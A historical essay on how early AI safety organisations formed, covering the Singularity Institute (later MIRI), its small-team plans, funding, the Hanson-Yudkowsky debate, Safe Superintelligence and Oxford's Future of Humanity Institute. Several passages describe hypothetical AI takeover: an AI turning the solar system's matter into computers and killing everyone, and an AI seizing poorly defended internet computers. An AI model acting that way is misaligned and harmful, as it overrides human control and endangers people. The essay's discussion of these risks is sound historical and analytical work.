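# How early AI safety organisations were built: research teams, research institutes and awareness-raising bodies

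## The people, the worry and the three kinds of organisation

Between about 2000 and 2015, a few hundred people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence, and feared this could end in disaster, set up the first organisations devoted to AI safety. They tried three kinds: a small closed team that would build a safe AI itself, an institute that would study the problem, and a body that would make others aware of it. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, tried all three at one time or another.

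### Three mailing lists

These people met by email. Their oldest meeting place was the Extropy Institute's Extropians list. The institute was a Californian group of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 19 in the spring of 1999 and later co-founded the Singularity Institute, admired the list's readers for their intelligence and their enthusiasm for the far future. But in *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) also reported three complaints he kept hearing about the list: there was too little talk of what to do now, nobody had the resources to do anything, and too many posts were poor.

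Yudkowsky responded by starting a second list, for "Singularitarians", and decided himself whom to admit. It opened on 11 April 1999. Some accounts say 11 March because the list's charter gives the launch as "Sunday, March 11th", but 11 March was a Thursday that year and Yudkowsky's announcement is dated 5 April. According to the charter, the list was meant to pool its members' time, brains, influence and money. He most wanted internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers to join, and remarked that the existing supporters had plenty of brains relative to money.

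The list was meant for exchanging information and help. Yudkowsky drew up subject tags for members to use when reporting how outsiders reacted to the idea of the Singularity, looking for employees or seed funding, asking for web space or a brain scan, or announcing a project. Arguments about ethics, or about whether a given future was desirable, belonged back on the Extropians list. In April 1999 the stated aim was to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible, and none of the tags covered safety or risk, the worry that later defined these organisations.

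The list that mattered most to the Singularity Institute was SL4, where the first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", a level on Yudkowsky's scale of shock levels for ideas about the future. Yudkowsky explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale measured what no longer shocked a person, though most people used it for what fascinated them. SL4 was for readers who could take the most extreme prospects calmly and did not want to go over the basics again. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. The same message invited readers to a live chat on a server that the Extropy Institute had lent, so the old list and the new one were still close.

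An exchange from SL4's second month gives some idea of who was on the list. On 12 March 2000 a member posted a *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, who had warned that new technologies might bring about something like human extinction within two generations. Three weeks later Greg A (2000), in *Re: washington post article*, proposed to solve the problem by spreading human control through successive waves of automation. This would use technology of the kind being developed by his own company, and he signed the message as chief executive. One thread proves little about a whole list, but the business pitch would have suited the Singularitarian list of 1999, whose charter invited proposals for companies and projects. That charter had not mentioned extinction.

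Nobody counted these readers, but the available evidence suggests that most of them worked outside universities and AI laboratories. Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who also funded it. The exceptions included Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, and K. Eric Drexler, the leading theorist of nanotechnology, whose endorsements open the institute's first long technical text. Another was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was at Yale when he published the 2002 paper that gave this community one of its central terms, "existential risk".

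As outsiders, they had no journal for the subject and few academic colleagues to ask for comments, so they got some of their feedback from the mailing lists. In April 2001 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of that technical text to the Extropians for open commentary before its official launch. For a long time they had little contact with working AI developers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Singularity Institute, told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the developers he had talked to were not necessarily aware of the problem, and that the institute's greatest contribution was pointing it out.

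### What they hoped for and what they feared

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "Singularity" in 1993. In this milieu it meant the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence is created and the future stops being predictable. The argument was that people today should not expect to foresee what a greater mind would do, just as a dog or a Neanderthal could not have foreseen the modern world. Some people held a weaker view. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, allowed for a Singularity that amounted to very fast economic growth, and thought the choice between the two versions should make little difference to what a person did about it.

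Under an older definition, a Singularitarian was someone who advocated the idea that a Singularity would come. Yudkowsky reserved the word for people who acted to make one more likely. He graded them at 25% for helping when a chance turned up, 50% for looking for chances and 80% for planning and creating them. People who intend to cause an event will soon need an organisation, unlike people who merely expect it.

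Yudkowsky wrote of his hope for endless growth in every human being's intelligence and length of life. Early in 2000, an Extropian attributed some members' impatience to their youth. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Message to Membership* that his four grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay alive until he had abolished death. He added that 150,000 people would die for each day of delay. That figure doesn't include the harm haste would do if the first superhuman intelligence turned out badly.

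The worry that AI might turn out badly depends on the idea of a seed AI, a first AI program that is not yet very capable but that its makers design to improve itself until it far exceeds human ability. The community website LessWrong describes the process as a program rewriting its own source code over many rounds without human help. Each round makes the program a better programmer for the next. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the technical text that Goertzel and Drexler endorsed, thought the improvement would most likely be very fast. The first AI to complete the process would potentially have almost unlimited physical power, so its builders could not count on a second attempt.

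A reader who doubts that AI will improve so quickly will doubt much of the rest, because if improvement takes years, people can watch the machine, correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky also gave a reason to prepare for rapid improvement that did not depend on his forecast being right. He compared the problem to planning a toll bridge. Whoever estimates the revenue should cautiously assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer should assume ten times as much, mostly heavy trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster assumes that AI will improve slowly, while a cautious designer prepares for a jump to superintelligence within weeks or hours. This is a good reason to prepare for the fast case, but it is not evidence that the fast case will happen.

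A machine could also be dangerous without being malicious. Yudkowsky recalled hearing an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which people ask an AI to solve a famous mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing equipment to do so, killing everyone in the process. *The Singularitarian Principles*, in its April 2001 revision, gives a blunter version, in which superintelligences with no particular reason to be fond of humans break them up for spare atoms. Yudkowsky admitted there that he had once been sure a superintelligence would also be supremely ethical. He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer assumed that such ethics would look like kindness to humans.

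Yudkowsky called the remedy "Friendly AI", meaning an AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans as it grows more capable. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction for general readers, defined it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity. The longer text added that a design must not rely on the AI being stupid or believing something false, since neither would last once the AI began to improve itself. For the same reason, Yudkowsky thought a list of forbidden acts would be nearly useless. He thought the difficulty unique to Friendly AI was building a system that wants to learn what is good and wants its makers' mistakes corrected.

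The wider term is existential risk. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. An existential risk affects all of humanity and allows no recovery. It would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce what that life could become. He excluded a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan because, though terrible, it would not destroy humanity's potential. Among sudden disasters, he tentatively ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth in likelihood, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living.

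Nanotechnology's place at the top of that list helps explain why people who feared AI were also in a hurry to build it. Nanotechnology here means machinery that assembles things atom by atom, including, in the worst case, weapons that copy themselves. Yudkowsky expected humans to build such weapons and use them on one another. He argued that a Friendly AI would help humanity survive nanotechnology far more than nanotechnology would help anyone create a Friendly AI, so AI had to come before nanotechnology. The argument fails if an AI built in a hurry is more dangerous than nanotechnology. Many Singularitarians thought time was short anyway. According to the *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, most of them agreed that if no Singularity had happened by 2030, an existential disaster had probably prevented it.

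### Three forms of organisation

People who shared this worry could still disagree about what sort of body to found. "Organisational form" here means a body's purpose, who may belong to it, what it expects of them, and what it produces.

| | Small research team | Research institute | Awareness-raising body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | Building the safe AI itself | Studying the problem | Changing what other people know or do |
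| Who may belong? | A very few, closely selected | Paid researchers and support staff | Organisers, and often anyone willing to help |
| What does it ask of them? | Full-time work, possibly in secret | A research career | Some time, money or public support |
| What does it produce? | A working AI | Papers and books | Events, letters, media coverage, volunteers |

A research institute may be an independent charity or part of a university. A mixed body combines two or more of the forms.

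An organisation's name is a poor guide to its form. The Singularity Institute called itself an institute, but its tax filings from 2000 to 2006 gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That is the purpose of a small research team. From April 2001 it was also a charity appealing to the public for donations, and in 2002 it appointed a volunteer coordinator. The mailing lists fit none of the three kinds of organisation. They put people in touch with one another, and Yudkowsky said he had no authority over other Singularitarians.

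### The bodies in order of founding

- **Foresight Institute (1986):** a Californian charity for nanotechnology, co-founded by Drexler, and the older model for the rest.
- **Singularity Institute (July 2000):** the main case; the *Timeline* has 27 July, but accounts differ on the day.
- **Singularity Action Group (active by 2003):** a separate group of Singularity activists.
- **Future of Humanity Institute (2005):** founded by Bostrom at Oxford, in part to study existential risks, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page.
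- **Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2012):** a research centre at the University of Cambridge, with Tallinn among its founders.
- **Future of Life Institute (2014):** a charity in the Boston area, also with Tallinn among its founders.

The Foresight Institute belongs on the list because the later founders knew it firsthand. Many of its first members had left the L5 Society, a space settlement club, for something smaller and more focused, much as the Singularitarians later left the Extropians list. In May 2000 Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his plan for a superhuman AI in time for a Foresight gathering, two months before he and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute.

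The early period ends around 2015, when large funders and AI companies came in. Until then, a new organisation had to find its own donors, usually a few rich individuals. The Singularity Institute's big appeal in the winter of 2005–06 relied on the investor Peter Thiel's offer to match gifts up to a total of $100,000. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, and later that month Elon Musk pledged the institute $10 million for research grants. OpenAI, a company-scale laboratory that said safety was part of its purpose, announced its founding that December. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017.

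The boundary is approximate, since Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014 and MIRI's largest grants came after 2015. But from about 2015, someone with the old worry could apply for a grant, or for a job at an AI company, without first founding an organisation.

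## The small research team that would build the AI itself

A small research team exists to build the safe AI itself, so its papers are only a by-product, whereas a research institute succeeds when it publishes good work that other people use. A paper that explains how to build a powerful AI may even help a rival who cares less about safety. The team also has little use for a wide membership, because supporters who can't work on the design can't do much except send money or recommend a programmer.

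A small team building an AI has almost nothing to show until the AI works, whereas an institute can point to its papers and an awareness-raising body to its audiences. The team has to ask people to believe in a half-finished design, which it can't show them if the design is secret. The Singularity Institute had this problem in 2001, and a company with billions of dollars had it in 2026.

### The change of plan in 2000

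The Singularity Institute grew out of a very different proposal. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) called for an open AI industry with a charity at its centre. Yudkowsky posted version 1.0 to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000, nearly seven months before the institute's founding. The goal was to build a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnological weapons. But Yudkowsky did not believe that one group could write it, because he thought a true mind was "simply too complex" for any single project with realistic funding. He expected that such a project would use up its resources writing and debugging a few simple algorithms.

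Yudkowsky wanted to spread the work across an industry, much as the World Wide Web had grown. Singularitarians would write a core AI architecture, Aicore, and publish the source code so that volunteers could test and extend it, as they did with the Linux operating system. Programmers elsewhere would add modules for particular subjects, such as chess or cash-flow analysis. The first commercial use would be modest, with AI helping programmers find bugs and making software cheaper to write. Profits would attract more programmers, and their improvements would go back into the core. A central project would then draw on all of this to build the seed AI. Yudkowsky guessed that it would take four years to gain a substantial number of users and hoped that six more would be enough for the rest of the plan.

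Yudkowsky expected the institute to start with one or two full-time developers and to grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. When the seed AI looked ready, the institute would run it privately, either on its own computers or on a supercomputer quietly rented for a few days for perhaps a couple of million dollars. He wanted committed Singularitarians in the leading positions partly so that nobody would back out at that point out of fear.

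By September 2000 he had given up most of the plan. In a note added at the top, he wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not currently plan to use an open-source method. He had replaced the long sequence of technologies with three stages of a seed AI designed by "a private research team". He kept the old plan as a fallback in case seed AI turned out to be harder than he now expected.

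His stated reason was mainly technical. He had come to understand seed AI better while writing the second version of his design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and thought it might take fewer resources than he had assumed. He did not argue in the note that an open project would be dangerous. The plan for a small team was therefore originally based on an estimate of how much work the AI would take. That estimate was optimistic, since a year later the institute had still not begun to write code for the AI.

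### Flare and the search for programmers

The institute's first programming project was more open than the new plan. On 23 July 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language intended for writing AI. It released Flare under an open-source licence and put the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin in charge, answerable only to the board (Singularity Institute, 2001). In his acceptance message, forwarded by Yudkowsky (2001) in *Fwd: flare announcement*, Myshkin said he looked forward to working with the volunteers who would make up the project.

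A Flare program, its data and ideally its state while running would all be XML, a format that nests labelled pieces of information inside one another. Programmers can add a new label to any piece without breaking what is already there. The Singularity Institute called such a language "annotative" and thought existing tools were inadequate for AI. Flare programs could easily modify the language and one another, so an AI written in Flare could examine and change its own source code, as a seed AI must.

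Yudkowsky also had an organisational reason to begin with a language. In his plan of January 2000, he had argued that Flare was not strictly necessary at first, because the early AI work could be done in the existing language Python. But Flare was conventional enough for him to hand over to someone else and much easier to explain to programmers than AI was. He expected it to bring the institute contacts, experience and credibility. He worried about ending up as "just another AI project with one or two researchers" and thought that an organisation needed some successes along the way to grow, which Flare was supposed to help provide.

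The Flare Project, an attempt to invent a programming language from scratch, did not get very far. Its website listed five people: Myshkin as manager, Yudkowsky on specifications and architecture, a senior architect and two software engineers. In the summer of 2001 they had no code and hoped to start writing it in late August. The institute cancelled the project in 2003, and there is little evidence about why. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of a Wikipedia article, attributes the end of the project to a greater focus on Friendly AI, while the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* also mentions technical difficulties. Both explanations are plausible, given how few people were working on such a large task.

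In April of the same year, nearly three years after the institute was founded, Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that it still needed bright programmers and an executive director. He also planned a book on rationality that might attract talented people.

### The argument for a few trusted people

The case for the small team is scattered over several texts. It has three premises and a conclusion:

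1. The first AI that can improve itself will decide what happens to everyone, so it matters enormously who builds it.
2. Designing such an AI takes rare insight, and extra programmers do little to supply it.
3. People who learned the design could build the AI without the safety, so its designers should keep it to themselves.
4. Therefore a few exceptional and trustworthy people should build the AI in private.

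The conclusion follows only if all of the premises hold. If insight is scarce but a leaked design does no harm, a few exceptional people should still do the work, and they may as well publish it. If a leak would be dangerous but the work needs thousands of people, the project has to be something like a government weapons programme. Even someone who accepts the whole argument would still have to work out which few people to trust.

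### Does the first self-improving AI settle the outcome?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed this in late 2008 in a debate with Yudkowsky on their blog. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). It begins with Hanson's story of an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks a venture capitalist for money. The company has found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, using better tools to make still better ones, until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He pointed out that tools often help to improve other tools, but the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. He counted at most three in human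 history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson also had a real example in the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who had come as close as anyone Hanson knew of to carrying out the UberTool plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. He led a skilled team that worked on this for years, and in 1968 they gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Other people took up his ideas, but the team's tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving its own tools.

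Yudkowsky replied that the important difference was how directly a competitor's output becomes one of its resources. Better text editing did little to make Engelbart's programmers cleverer, whereas an AI that improves its own design also improves the designer. Yudkowsky thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He added that an AI could seize poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson saw no reason why one success should help an AI towards the next any more than it helps a human team that makes tools.

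The Engelbart case is good evidence that foresight, a head start and an able team are not enough. It is weaker evidence about machines that redesign themselves, because Engelbart had no such machine. The disagreement still matters a great deal for what sort of organisation to found. If Hanson is right, a secret team could be the first to build a self-improving AI and gain very little from its secrecy, because others would soon catch up.

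### Is insight scarcer than labour?

Hanson's second lesson from Engelbart was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools. He therefore doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Hanson called a design "lumpy" if its quality depends on a few crucial choices. Someone who wants a very small team to build an AI is betting that the design of a mind is lumpy. In January 2000, Yudkowsky had instead thought that building an AI would need an industry.

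In September 2005, Corwin (2005), in *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, quoted an argument on SL4 by Michael Wilson, who had worked in commercial software engineering and had tried to design a general AI with other people. Wilson said that designing one as a group didn't work for any nontrivial design. General AI was very hard to understand and even harder to explain. It also didn't divide neatly into parts, so each person needed to understand more than how their own part connected to the rest. He would not have been surprised if the first general AI came from "one mad genius", perhaps with a team of programmers to carry out instructions and build the supporting systems.

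To see why this would favour a small group, suppose that everyone working on a design has to stay in agreement with everyone else. A group of 10 people has 45 pairs who must coordinate, and a group of 100 has 4,950. (A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs.) The larger group has ten times as many people to do the work but 110 times as many pairs to keep in agreement.

Real organisations avoid most of this by dividing up the work, so that people working on different parts rarely need to talk to each other. The arithmetic is an argument against a large team only if Wilson was right that a mind doesn't divide into parts. The plan of January 2000 assumed that it did, since outside programmers were to write the modules for different subjects. Even so, Yudkowsky suspected that in early versions two modules might work together only if the programmer who wrote one knew about the other, which is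 the same problem of pairs on a smaller scale.

Corwin rejected the idea of the lone genius. He could not think of anyone who had produced both the innovative theory and the complete final design of something complicated. Two graduate students started Google with a simple idea, but they did not design its computer clusters, its file system or the software that split up its computations, and those systems shaped the company in ways the founders had not planned. A single designer also makes conceptual mistakes, gets stuck, or prefers to work on more interesting problems. But Corwin thought that a large organisation, such as a business unit on the scale of Microsoft's, would also be a mistake. He and Wilson disagreed about whether one person could do the central work, but neither proposed a team of a hundred.

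Adrian Tymes, who had built complex systems himself, raised a different objection when he wrote to Yudkowsky in April 2001. He said that people who keep their detailed notes private take practically forever to finish complex projects. Publishing the notes lets others help and makes the author put them in order. While a plan stays in someone's head, they can easily believe it is better organised than it is. Tymes had once posted a calculator for plasma engines and noticed errors in it only afterwards, without any reader pointing them out. If he was right, a secretive team loses outside help and has a harder time seeing the gaps in its own design.

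I find nothing in these exchanges that settles how lumpy the design of a mind is.

Wilson was generalising from his own attempts and Corwin from other kinds of software. In 2005 there was no finished general AI, so nobody could check their claims against one.

### Keeping the design secret

In January 2000 Yudkowsky was not worried that someone might misuse his published ideas about AI, because he thought anyone bright enough to build part of Aicore without his help was also bright enough to plan their own route to the Singularity. By 2012 the institute took the opposite view. According to *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, a strategy post from June of that year, most of the team's work would concern AI architecture in general, with a smaller part on the theory of making AI friendly. The architecture work could become more dangerous if it reached a wider community that cared less about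 safety. Even if the institute published everything to do with safety, most of the team's work would therefore have to stay private.

Small teams also find it easier to keep secrets. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of leaking the design each year, independently of the others. A team of 10 would then have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of going ten years without a leak, while a team of 100 would have about a 0.004% chance (0.99^1000).

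The small team does far better, but it would still probably leak within the decade. More reliable members would improve its odds a lot. If each person's yearly risk of leaking were 0.1%, 10 people would have about a 90% chance of keeping the secret for ten years, and even 100 people would have about a 37% chance. Making everyone ten times as reliable helps as much as making the team ten times smaller. The 1% is invented, and real leaks are not independent, since one quarrel can make several people leave at once. But the calculation explains why the institute cared so much about trustworthiness as well as talent.

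Hanson questioned whether people outside the team should want it to keep its secrets. When competitors can learn about one another's work, they copy the best of it, and the gap between the winner and the rest shrinks. He thought this was the main reason farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than some earlier innovations. People who fear that one competitor will dominate the others should therefore welcome leaks.

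Yudkowsky agreed that leaks would narrow the gap but disagreed that dominance was the thing to fear. A mind more powerful than any other could still be Friendly in his sense if it did not kill people or tell them what to do. On this view the danger lies in the AI's values, and a leak is bad because it could help a careless team finish first. Hanson's advice makes more sense to someone who doubts that any team can be relied on to get the values right.

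### Why would anyone trust the team?

This doubt is a serious problem for a team that needs other people's money. A donor to a secret project is much like the investor in Hanson's story, who hears an enormous promise and has little to check it against. Other AI researchers have a further reason for suspicion. If the team is right that the first self-improving AI will decide everyone's future, the team's success would decide theirs without giving them a say. Hanson argued similarly that if Engelbart's team really had a chance of displacing everyone else, the rest of the world should have worried about how friendly that team was.

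Readers of *Building toward a Friendly AI team* raised more practical doubts. One commenter understood the plan to be a team with a single philosophical thinker like Yudkowsky and a number of mathematicians, and asked how the others would catch that person's mistakes. If the institute could not find a second such thinker who was good enough, the commenter thought, that was reason enough not to build the team. Another complained that the institute's core people talked a great deal about elite mathematical ability but had no interesting achievements in mathematics. A team that keeps its best work private cannot answer this complaint by publishing a theorem. It has to rely on its members' earlier reputations, and in 2012 the institute had little reputation of that kind.

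The post conceded that a team hosted by the institute might not be the right way to make AI go well, and left this open for further research. But it argued to doubters that working towards one would make the institute a better organisation and bring capable, trustworthy people into the field, both of which would be useful whatever the institute decided later. This is a reasonable argument for hiring good people and keeping proper accounts, but it gives much less support to the small team itself, because a research institute would benefit from the same things.

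Another reply is to let a few outsiders see the work if they agree to keep it secret, so that they can vouch for it. However, this makes the team less closed, and everyone else has to trust the outsiders as well.

### Whether the team ever came together

In June 2012, nearly twelve years after the Singularity Institute was founded, its Friendly AI team was still something to "build toward". The institute was then raising less than $1 million a year, and its list of improvements included hiring a professional bookkeeper. It wanted team members who met six demanding criteria, from mathematical talent to altruism, and admitted that the number of people on Earth who qualified might be very close to zero. The institute never assembled the team, so this model failed there before anyone could test whether a small group of brilliant people could build a safe AI.

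Part of the idea returned in 2018, when MIRI adopted a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research. Academic researchers ordinarily publish unless there is a reason not to, but MIRI reversed this default for much of its work because it was concerned that spreading the results might be risky. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it still published a series that year on embedded agency, the problem of how to understand an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI also hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer.

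MIRI's experience suggests that secrecy need not drive donors away. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave it $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant until then, and large cryptocurrency donations followed in 2021. But MIRI had been publishing for many years by that time, so donors could judge it by its earlier work. A new group with the same policy might have found it much harder to raise money.

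MIRI later moved away from its private research. In 2023 Yudkowsky was publicly calling for a halt to the development of advanced AI, which he would have had little reason to do if he expected MIRI to build safe AI itself soon. In 2024 MIRI started a team to work on the technical side of AI governance.

### Safe Superintelligence

The recent organisation most like the team Yudkowsky had in mind is Safe Superintelligence Inc., a company that former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. Singh reported in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (October 2026) that the company's website gave it "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Its founders planned to advance the AI's abilities while keeping safety ahead of them, and to avoid the usual cycle of product releases. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a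 Chinese technology report by 机器之心, notes that the company published no research in its first two years and that for most of this time its website held little more than a mission statement and a link for applicants.

The company is larger than the Singularity Institute ever was, but still small for its field. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that it had more than 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. At the invented leak rate of 1% per person per year, 50 people have about a 37% chance of keeping a secret for two years, the same chance as 10 people have over ten years.

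Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* reports that Gross, one of the company's founders, has already left for Meta, a competitor. In 2012, the Singularity Institute worried that Google or a hedge fund might hire away people with dangerous knowledge. Gross's move shows that even a founder may leave a team like this, though it is not evidence that he revealed anything.

Safe Superintelligence has had much less trouble raising money than the Singularity Institute did. It raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a reported valuation of $32 billion. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia took a stake in it. Singh, citing *The Economist*, puts Nvidia's investment at $5 billion and the startup's total funding at $8 billion. Sutskever's reputation explains some of this, but Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to the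 deal only after the startup had given it "rare access" to its secret research. The public had seen neither a product nor a demonstration.

The sums also point to the cost of computing, which the old argument mostly left out when it compared insight with labour. In 2000 Yudkowsky hoped that a few days on a rented supercomputer might be enough. Safe Superintelligence expected Nvidia's investment to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. A team that needs this much hardware can keep its staff small, but it needs very rich backers, who may want results sooner than the researchers do.

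By August 2026, Globes had reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said that Safe Superintelligence would launch its first model within days. Singh, writing in October, mentions no such launch and describes the company as one of 29 research laboratories founded over two years, fewer than 35% of which had released anything commercial.

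## The research institute, as an independent charity and inside a university

The AI team that the Singularity Institute hoped to assemble depended on a few exceptional people. A research institute, by contrast, should be able to carry on after losing its best people. A legal body can own property and sign contracts no matter who runs it. A board can appoint successors, who can be paid from the institute's budget. Publications stay useful to other researchers after their authors have left.

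In 2002 the Singularity Institute was a legal entity with a board and some publications, but it had only one paid research post and nearly lost it. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, had millions of pounds in funding and about 40 staff at its peak. But it had no legal existence apart from the university, so it ended when the university closed it in 2024.

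An independent charity such as the Singularity Institute and a university centre such as FHI differ mainly in who has power over them.

| | Independent charity | University centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors, often only one or two at first | Donors and research funders, through the university |
| Whom may it hire? | Anyone it can afford and persuade | People who satisfy the university's panels and pay scales |
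| Who judges the work? | The board, the donors and anyone who reads it | Journals, grant-makers and academic colleagues |
| Who can close it? | The board, or donors who stop giving | The university |

### One researcher and two donors

The Singularity Institute became a charity within nine months of its founding. *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced on 8 April 2001 that the institute was now a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which meant American donors could deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A charity of this kind has no owners, so its founders can't sell it or take its money with them if they leave.

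In a longer notice for the Foresight Institute's website, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the Singularity Institute was analysing seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity, and was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. In the long term, it meant to design, develop and teach a seed AI. So although its purpose was to build an AI, its daily work was already closer to that of a research institute.

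Most of this depended on Brian and Sabine Atkins. In November 2002 Brian Atkins told supporters that the couple, who had been paying for Yudkowsky's research fellowship, could no longer support the institute materially after a long series of personal financial problems. They would stay on its board, and its main fund was safe.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, told supporters that the fellowship had cost $24,000 a year, plus rent-free housing on property the Atkinses owned. He thought replacing both would cost about $32,000 a year. Another donor had covered four months, starting in November. After that, Yudkowsky would live on his savings, and if they ran low he would look for a job that left him enough energy to do some work on the Singularity. He said he would regard taking such a job as a failure, because nobody could realistically do the Singularity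 work part-time.

He did not expect much from large foundations. He thought most of them had interests too narrow for such an unusual project and took many months to decide. They also left decisions to committees "whose members are afraid of looking foolish to each other". He had more hope for a small foundation whose founder could decide quickly, and the most hope for an individual donor.

The remark about committees helps explain why someone might want to work inside a university. If colleagues object to a strange project at Oxford, a committee member who backs it can cite the university's reputation, whereas someone who backed the Singularity Institute in 2002 could cite only the institute's own website and documents.

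Yudkowsky also had a conflict of interest, since he was both the institute's research fellow and one of its directors. The institute had therefore adopted a voluntary rule to pay him only from donations that donors had specifically released for the fellowship. This protected donors, but it also meant that the main fund could grow while he ran out of money.

The institute survived on a small income. *SIAI*, a 2011 review of its finances, lists its tax returns from 2002 onwards. For 2002, 2003 and 2004 the institute filed Form 990-EZ, so its income must have been under $100,000 in each of those years. The tax authority then reserved this short return for charities with yearly receipts below $100,000 and assets below $250,000. For 2005 the institute filed the full Form 990, which suggests that it had outgrown the limit, although any charity may choose the longer form. The returns for 2003 and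 2004 still record grants to Yudkowsky, so the fellowship continued in some form after the Atkinses' money ended.

### Managers before researchers

In spring 2004 the institute appointed two people, neither of them a researcher. It announced Tyler Emerson as executive director on 4 March and Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, as advocacy director on 7 April. Emerson's field was running charities and raising money for them.

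Emerson (2004) listed the donors for March and April in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*. Edwin Evans gave $7,000 and Mikko Rauhala $1,200. Five people signed up for monthly gifts, three of them for $10 a month. Two more made one-off gifts of $200. One of these two was Michael Wilson, a software engineer who argued the following year that groups cannot design a general AI.

If all the monthly donors paid in both months, the total was $9,160, about three-quarters of it from Evans. The monthly gifts came to $280 a month, or $3,360 a year, which would have paid for about seven weeks of Yudkowsky's old fellowship. The institute now depended on a few other people instead of the Atkinses. At least one of them seems to have kept giving, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* lists an Edwin Evans among the donors who have each given at least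 $500,000.

Emerson was also looking for major donors to match other people's gifts up to $10,000. The money would pay Yudkowsky what Emerson called a "subsistence salary", and one donor had pledged the first $2,000. Peter Thiel's matching offer in the winter of 2005–06 was for $100,000.

According to the bulletin, the institute's main project was still to build a Friendly seed AI, and two people, including Yudkowsky, had confirmed places on the development team. But the institute had a policy of not starting any project with a major potential for existential risk until it had proof that the result would be good for all of humanity. The theory needed for such a proof was unfinished, so the institute had to complete that theory before it could start building the AI.

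Two other changes made the institute look more like an established charity. In 2004 Michael Roy Ames, a volunteer, formed a Canadian branch. The Canadian tax authority recognised it as a charity, so Canadian donors could also claim tax relief. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005. It gave a presentation at Stanford University that year, and Thiel's offer came in December. Being closer to investors and technology companies probably helped the institute get that offer, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

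By the end of 2005 the institute had survived the loss of its founding donors, but it would have had much more trouble surviving without Yudkowsky. Although Wilson had joined him as a researcher by then, Yudkowsky had written nearly all of the institute's main texts.

### A centre at Oxford

FHI also owed its start to one rich man, James Martin, but he gave his money to a university. Martin had made his fortune in information technology, and in 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom had met Martin some years earlier. When he learned that Martin planned to fund research on the future, he made his case to Oxford's development office, and a small part of the gift paid for FHI.

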